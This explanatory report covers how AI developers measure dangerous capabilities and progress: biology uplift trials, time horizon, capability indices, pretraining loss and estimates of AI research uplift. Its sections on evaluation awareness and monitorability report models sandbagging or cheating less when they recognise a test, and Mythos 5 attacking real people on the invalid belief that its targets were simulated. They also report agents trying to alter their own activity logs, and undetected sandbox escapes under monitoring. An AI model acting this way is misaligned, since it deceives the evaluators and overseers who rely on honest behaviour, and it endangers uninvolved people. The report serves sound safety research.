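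Anthropic's judgments about known biological and chemical weapons changed accordingly. In February 2025, it judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need its stronger protections. In May 2025, it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule this out, so it turned the protections on. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 stated that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the same model was below the threshold for new weapons.

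OpenAI did the same in July 2025, when as a precaution it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Being unable to rule out a dangerous capability is a sensible reason for caution, but it is nearly useless as a measure of how far away danger is. It can be true of a model just short of the threshold or one well past it, and it can result from weak tests as easily as from strong abilities.

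### Do high scores help novices in a laboratory?

Knowledge tests suggest that AI overtook many human experts in practical biology some time ago. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, contains 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions from their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent.

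But in a threat scenario involving a novice, the danger depends on what the novice can do with the model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

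Tests that ask people to plan a weapon on paper are closer to the threat. Anthropic ran a small trial for its May 2025 models in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Few tests have numerical cut-offs, but for this one Anthropic had estimated that an increase of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Although the result was below 2.8, the company switched on its stronger protections. With so few participants, the true effect could easily have been above that figure.

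The effect was much smaller in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial, held between June and August 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the group with only the internet.

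| What was compared | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions: experts against o3 alone | 22% | 44% |
| Written acquisition plans: internet against Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% |
| Core laboratory sequence: internet against AI | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells, one laboratory task: internet against AI | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The laboratory trial is the best evidence that a high benchmark score can exaggerate the danger, because it tested people doing physical work. But it doesn't rule out that AI helped. The two completion rates represent only five people in one group and four in the other, too few to reveal much about a difference. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a combined analysis estimated that its chance of success on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest hindrance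 to a large benefit.

Trials like this are also slow. The participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. A developer that waits for a laboratory trial before judging a model's risk will have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Benchmarks give results quickly but are a poor guide to real harm, so the practical course is to use benchmarks for warning and trials to work out how seriously to take the benchmark scores.

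### When a model recognizes the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, makes that assumption doubtful. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that the problem increasingly affects tests for behavior that could lead to loss of control. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

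A model that recognizes it is being tested for an ability could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluation awareness therefore makes a failure weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a genuine pass would still prove that it has the ability and so set a lower bound on what it can do. Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of what a model chooses to do, because the model may behave well only while it thinks someone is checking.

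Estimates of how often models suspect they are being tested depend on the definition. In AISI's tests before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure, counting only cases in which internal signals linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. It gave 43 percent, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

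Two experiments bear on that question. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative one, in which models faced a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34 percent of runs. When an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

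*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and false descriptions shifted its results in opposite directions.

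The two findings are compatible, because the line peralice added revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. If results depend on what a model thinks the test is for, developers cannot correct them by a fixed amount, because the model may guess a different purpose each time.

A model can also use the belief that it is being tested as an excuse for harmful behavior. During a cyber test at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior in a test as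 important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. This is sound advice because a model that can convince itself it is in a simulation can also do so when it isn't in one.

### Harder to monitor

Testers have learned much of what they know about sandbagging by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS. Monitorability, the extent to which monitors can catch a model doing something undesirable, therefore matters for capability tests as well as for everyday use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI technical report from December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

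One of those properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

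In another experiment, AISI instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The study tested what models can do when instructed and did not measure how often they do such things in ordinary use.

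Developers have seen the same decline. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged lower monitorability in Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI reported a marked drop for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter records of their own activity. In those cases the attempts were visible in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

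AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. A model's failure on a capability test is therefore less reassuring than it used to be, because a model that can do forty minutes' worth of work unseen has considerably more room to plan a convincing failure than one that can do only six.

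## What do general measures of capability say about the pace of progress?

Dangerous-capability tests are poor at showing how far away a danger is, but a developer can still measure how fast its models are improving overall. General measures of capability put models from different years on one scale, so staff can plot the results and see whether progress is speeding up. They don't test for any particular danger. The main measures are capability indices, pretraining loss and time horizon, which grades a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take people.

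### Time horizon

METR introduced time horizon in 2025. David Rein, one of the researchers behind it, discusses the method in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode. METR first finds out how long skilled people need for each task in a collection, most of it software work. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises:

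P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.7. The model completes a one-hour task, two doublings below the horizon, about 80 percent of the time, and a 16-hour task, two doublings above it, about 20 percent of the time. These are hours of human work, and the model may need only minutes.

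METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It noted then that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for that. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later update, reports that horizons doubled about every three and a half months among more recent models, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

Individual readings fit the faster trend. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and in March 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon therefore doubled at least 1.7 times in about four months, or at least once every two and a half months. Two readings are weak evidence of a trend, though, especially if METR used different versions of its task collection.

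METR could say only "at least" because Mythos Preview was near the limit of what its tasks could measure. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. Suppose the hardest tasks in a collection are ten that take 16 hours each. With β still at 0.7, a model with a 20-hour horizon would complete between five and six of them on average, and a model with a 40-hour horizon about seven. Luck can shift the count by one or two, so the testers could not reliably tell the two models apart. METR will have the same problem with stronger models until it adds longer tasks, and somebody has to spend days on each new task to establish how long it takes a human.

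Time horizon is therefore best for describing the recent past, and it becomes less informative just as models become most worrying. It also mixes several abilities, because longer tasks tend to need more specialist knowledge as well as more persistence. A longer horizon may partly reflect that a model knows more.

### The capability index

Single benchmarks similarly stop measuring progress once scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020. GPT-3 got 43.9 percent that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so an honest test-taker can't get much above 93 percent. The scores levelled off after 2023 because they were near this limit, not because AI progress had nearly stopped.

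The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI progress, builds it with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula in its version for single questions:

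P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *d*)))

θ is the model's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. The same curve can describe a model's score on a whole benchmark.

If an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 155, and *a* is 0.1 for both, a model with an ability of 140 should score 73 percent on the easy benchmark and 18 percent on the hard one. A model with an ability of 150 should score 88 and 38 percent. If a third model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50 percent, its ability is 155, so it has a place on the scale even though it never took the easy one. In practice nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a program searches for the combination that best reproduces all the known scores. The units are arbitrary,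 and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Scores on the index began rising faster in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and estimated that progress became 90 percent faster. It also found that METR's time horizons began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024.

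Epoch AI's 2026 report tested whether the acceleration was real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared how well each predicted later models. They did this for ECI, time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index made from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. All but the WeirdML index had accelerated. Two separate straight lines described the trend best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

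WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so acceleration would have been hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model automatically. They are therefore a decent guide to progress in cyberattacks and AI research, but a much weaker guide to progress in practical biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

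ECI shows no obvious second break in the first half of 2026. The record score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points a year. The uncertainty is large compared with the changes a developer wants to detect. The 90 percent interval for Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which equals more than five months of progress at the current rate.

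The industry-wide trend can also obscure differences between companies. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year and still running, points out that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Many people credit the later acceleration to AI coding agents helping with research. nostalgebraist asks whether it could instead be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had seen earlier. The question matters because the two explanations have opposite implications for how close Anthropic is to recursive self-improvement, and the index alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

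Epoch AI can also combine the index with data on the computing power used in training to estimate how much of an improvement came from better software. Davidson's proposed alarm needs such an estimate.

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic calculates its own index, AECI, with the same method. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside description of AECI, explains that the company combines internal and external benchmarks. The internal ones help with the ceiling because a company can write new tests when its models score near the top of the old ones, but outsiders can't inspect these internal tests.

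On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published scores for several internal models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the release by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists 175.8 for an internal model from August, 181.8 for one from September and 186.3 for one from November. Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, scored 179.4. At ECI's rate of 14 points a year, the gap between the November model and Fable 5.2 would equal about six months of progress.

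That conversion assumes that a point means the same on both indices, and near the top it probably doesn't. Among older models, every one from GPT-4o to o3 with public scores on both indices differs by less than two points. But Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch AI's index (ECI) and 169.9 on Anthropic's (AECI). The difference could come from the benchmarks, from the way Anthropic runs the models, or from both. Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. A rate of progress measured on AECI therefore can't be compared directly with one measured on ECI.

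The choice of models matters too. METR's chart of Anthropic's models shows AECI rising 29 points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a single jump followed by a milder acceleration also fit the data quite well.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss needs no tasks at all. The developer sets aside some text that the model has not trained on, runs the pretrained model through it and records the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

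*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(token | everything before it)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach zero on real text because people are never entirely predictable.

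Companies rarely publish their models' pretraining losses, because competitors can learn from them how good a company's methods are. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which was kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After the trend changed in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the increase as roughly four to ten times.

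A small drop in loss can mean a large improvement in prediction. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that the model gave to the right token rose from 40 to 47 percent. Over 100 tokens this advantage compounds, so Astra would give the actual text a probability about 1.6 million times higher than GPT-4o would. At the old rate, a drop of that size would have taken six and a half years. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November with a loss of 0.732.

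Kaplan published Anthropic's curve two weeks after Pachocki's. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for the internal model of November. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the curves' shapes but not their heights.

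Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year up to Mythos Preview and by about 0.043 a year after it, so its rate of decline roughly doubled, while OpenAI's increased sevenfold. This is a rough calculation from three points, and the second period is only seven months long. Still, if a single industry-wide cause were behind the break in OpenAI's trend, one might expect Anthropic's trend to have changed by a more similar amount.

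### Why did OpenAI's loss start to fall faster?

The most alarming explanation is that AI had begun to speed up OpenAI's research, in which case the loss curve would be an early sign of recursive self-improvement.

A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, the company applied two years of ordinary human research in a few months, along with chips it hadn't been able to use well before. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. The timing fits well, and a failed scale-up would produce the long flat stretch before the break. This explanation doesn't rule out some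 help from AI.

Better data is another candidate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the published training methods and the public data collections of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better methods. The models were far smaller than a frontier model, and the researchers judged them by easy benchmarks because loss on a fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on such different data. If the result holds at large scale, a company could bend its loss curve sharply by improving its training data. AI might also have helped improve the data, by filtering text or writing new material.

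The break could also come partly from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the graph's shape is an artifact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The blog's author doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. All of that text is OpenAI's own code, so if newer models were trained on more code like it, the loss would fall faster on this text than on writing in general.

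A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could distort the graph. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary and so tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, if a model's negative logarithms for a passage add up to 100, the loss is 0.80 when the passage is cut into 125 tokens and 1.00 when it is cut into 100. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss would look too high next to GPT-4's, and some real progress before 2026 would be missing from the graph. That would make the later acceleration look bigger than it was, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 itself unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

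Release dates can distort the slope in a similar way. If a company finishes pretraining two models a year apart, but releases the first after nine months and the second after three, the releases are six months apart and the loss seems to fall twice as fast as it did.

OpenAI could narrow these possibilities down with data it already has:

| Data | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to pretrain each model | More chips from better methods and data |
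| Loss on several kinds of text, per character instead of per token | Real improvement from an artifact of the text or the tokenizer |
| The date each pretraining run finished | Faster progress from faster releases |
| When staff found each major improvement, and how much AI contributed | A backlog of human research from research that AI sped up |

The curve will also help distinguish the two explanations. If gw's explanation is right, the decline should slow within a few model generations as the backlog runs out. If the cause is a feedback loop, the decline should continue or get steeper. The November model's extra fall of 0.029 equals about ten weeks of decline at the new rate, but one such point isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

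### Is loss a good measure?

Pachocki published the data to argue that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure and eventually use it to set common limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that modern AI comes mainly from one simple process, training a predictor on an enormous amount of data, and that most other techniques harness the intelligence this process creates. If so, loss directly measures the source of a model's abilities. Loss also doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. It may therefore give developers warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.

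Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He mainly objects that it leaves out everything that happens after that stage. The table shows the loss and AECI figures that 机器之心 took from his article, with Epoch AI's scores for the same models as an independent check. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

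| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss (error in predicting text), but o3 is 22 points ahead on Anthropic's index, or about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but is much less capable. An alarm set at a loss between the two would have gone off for GPT-4.5 but not for o3. Scores from Epoch AI, which has no stake in the dispute, show the same pattern.

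The table also gives some support to Pachocki. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scores about ten points higher. When later training is roughly the same, better prediction does seem to mean a more capable model. A developer can use loss to judge how good its base model is, but still has to find out how much reinforcement learning will add.

That unknown part can be very large. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while ECI rose by 27 points. A developer tracking only loss would have missed the whole acceleration of 2024. In 2026, loss fell much faster, while ECI stayed close to its existing trend, at least until June. Perhaps the gains in loss had not yet carried over to finished models. If so, OpenAI's loss was an early warning, and a developer tracking only ECI would have been warned later.

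In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a developer could reach that dangerous capability without any further drop in pretraining loss.

Kaplan also objects that a company could game the measure. It could change how it ends a training run, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format, and the loss would look worse even though the finished model was just as good. Larsen and colleagues give a more extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.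 They think auditors could catch crude tricks like this by reading the training code and data, but they expect disputes over what counts as gaming, for instance when a company changes its training objective for good reasons.

A company could fake a bad loss with almost no harm to its business, since customers don't choose models by their loss. To make a model look weak on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the scores. The ease of faking loss is a serious problem if regulators or competitors rely on the figure, but it matters much less for a developer judging its own position, which has no reason to deceive itself. Loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, and this affects everyone who uses the measure.

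Both men prefer loss to the older practice of judging models by the computing power used to train them. 机器之心 reports that, according to Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train than California's threshold of 10^26. Kaplan thinks algorithms are improving so quickly that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

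### From a score to a danger

A developer that knew its exact rate of progress would still need to know what score corresponds to a dangerous ability. None of these measures provides that score, and past decisions about which models need stronger protections are of limited help in estimating it. Anthropic activated its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet the two models score almost the same on Epoch AI's index, at 143.0 and 141.8 with overlapping intervals.

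There is also no single score at which a model becomes dangerous in general. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber ability but only High for biology, though the model has one loss and one index score. A model trained heavily on code could cross a cyber threshold at a lower overall score than one that wasn't.

Time horizon is measured in hours of human work, which are meaningful outside AI, but the usual 50 percent standard has no special connection with harm. The model with a four-hour horizon completes a 16-hour task only 20 percent of the time. If that task is a cyberattack and the attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent. If the task is releasing a pathogen and a failed attempt gets the attacker arrested, the chance stays at 20 percent because there is no second attempt.

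New abilities can appear at levels no earlier model has reached, so extending the trend won't show everything a future model can do. Du et al. (2024) concluded that researchers cannot predict every ability of a model by extrapolating from models with higher loss. When OpenAI's graph came out, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the vertical axis.

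Suppose a developer estimates that a dangerous ability will appear between 5 and 30 points above its strongest model's score. At 14 points a year, that is between four months and a little over two years away. If progress doubles in speed, the range becomes two months to just over one year. Even if the developer knew the pace exactly, its longest estimate would still be six times its shortest, and only evidence about the dangerous ability itself could reduce that ratio.

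## How can a developer tell whether AI is speeding up its own research?

General measures of capability show an acceleration only after it has produced better models, and they don't show what caused it. For example, Epoch AI's index rose faster in 2024, probably because of reasoning training, but AI could do very little research on its own at the time. To find out whether AI caused an acceleration, a developer has to look at how its researchers work and what they produce.

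### Four quantities that people confuse

The many numbers companies have published about AI's effect on their research measure four different things. The simplest is code output, the amount of code each person adds to the company's systems.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises the effective working speed of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares an uplift of ten to a bubble around the company in which ten days pass for every day outside. This would help more than hiring ten times as many researchers, because a large team has to coordinate and some steps have to wait for others. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a stricter definition in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. It assumes the company spends as much on running AI as on salaries, and compares researchers with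 what they could do using only the AI that was public in January 2023. Without conditions like these, a company could report a higher uplift than its rival just because it spent more or chose an earlier baseline.

A company can measure how fast its algorithms are improving by training small models with its methods from two dates. If the January methods need four times as much computing power as the December ones to reach the same score, the company's algorithms improved fourfold that year.

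Anthropic's threshold for AI research uses overall acceleration, which is the rate of a company's capability progress from all sources divided by the rate in an earlier baseline period.

Each of these quantities only partly determines the next. Writing code is only part of a researcher's work, researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and better algorithms are only one reason models improve. Code output can therefore rise very sharply while overall progress speeds up only a little.

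### From code to researcher uplift

The best-known measure is how much code engineers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024. The company says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

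In a note that METR published in July, Kwa (2026) worked out how much uplift the count implies. The note gives the opinion of one METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, and some colleagues disagree with it. Kwa starts from the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1−β)

*Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of everything else (such as planning, writing and discussing results), and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If AI multiplies code by *M* and does nothing for other work, the uplift is

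*U* = *M*^β

Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median answer from the people he asked. Eightfold growth in code then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83, because each of the three doublings multiplies research output by 1.41.

The uplift depends heavily on β. It would be exactly 2 if researchers spent only a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70 percent. Kwa acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary β. Outsiders can only guess at its value, but a developer could check its own records from before 2025.

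### Why it hardly matters whether code can replace other work

Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so the mix of coding and other work in its projects must have changed. Many people would instead estimate the uplift by assuming a fixed mix, which can't explain that rise. Suppose every project needs one day of coding and one day of other work. If AI makes coding eight times faster, a project takes one and an eighth days instead of two, which is an uplift of 1.78. The company would then complete 1.78 times as many projects, so its code output would also rise only 1.78-fold. Even if coding took no time at all, code output could only double.

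Kwa therefore uses a more general formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. This number describes how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, and researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

When σ is 1, these reduce to the Cobb-Douglas result. Kwa solved them for an eightfold rise in code with β at one half:

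| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 (very good substitutes) | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so code output can rise eightfold only if AI has made coding far faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and much of the eightfold rise comes from that extra time rather than from faster coding.

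The cancellation happens only because output has risen about eightfold, and it is most exact at a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. If code output had risen twentyfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 for a σ of 0.5 and 6.0 for a σ of 2. Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter, so the method is likely to become less reliable. A company can fix this by recording how its researchers divide their time, which shows which row of the table applies. If they now spend 17 percent of their time on coding, it is the first row, and if they spend 83 percent, it is the third.

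### What could make the uplift smaller

Kwa's simple model treats all code alike, but AI probably speeds up writing routine, low-stakes code more than writing high-stakes code, on which a lot depends. Kwa therefore separates the two and assumes that the speedup for high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between them, low-stakes code is now 22.6 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster, and the uplift is 2.49. Other plausible divisions of time give an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66.

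AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. In a 2025 trial by METR, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (range 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. The split model then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, and output per person has more than tripled since, though later models don't seem much wordier.

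That argument is weaker against a related problem, that some of the new code may be barely useful. When code takes little effort to produce, people write things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the links between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a statistical analysis for one quick check. Better models make such extras even easier to produce, so they could account for part of the recent rise. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of output exaggerates their value, because the company probably wouldn't have assigned someone to them for that long.

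If people use their time well, an extra that AI makes 25 times faster to write must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as the same amount of ordinary code, because otherwise they would spend the time on something else. But people may not use their time well, since coding with AI can be more fun than thinking about results, and some employers encourage it. Kwa expects this distortion to get worse as uplift grows.

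Using the average increase in code output can also overstate the uplift, because the formula has diminishing returns. If one person in ten produces 53 times as much code as before and the other nine produce three times as much, the average increase is eightfold. The square root of eight gives an uplift of 2.8, but taking the square root for each person and then averaging gives 2.3.

These problems can add up. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains has no value, useful code has risen only 2.7-fold and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6. But the calculation also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI makes that work even 1.3 times faster, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 and thinks one below 2 is unlikely. That is a sensible central estimate, but the code count alone is consistent with anything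 from about 1.6 to 3.2.

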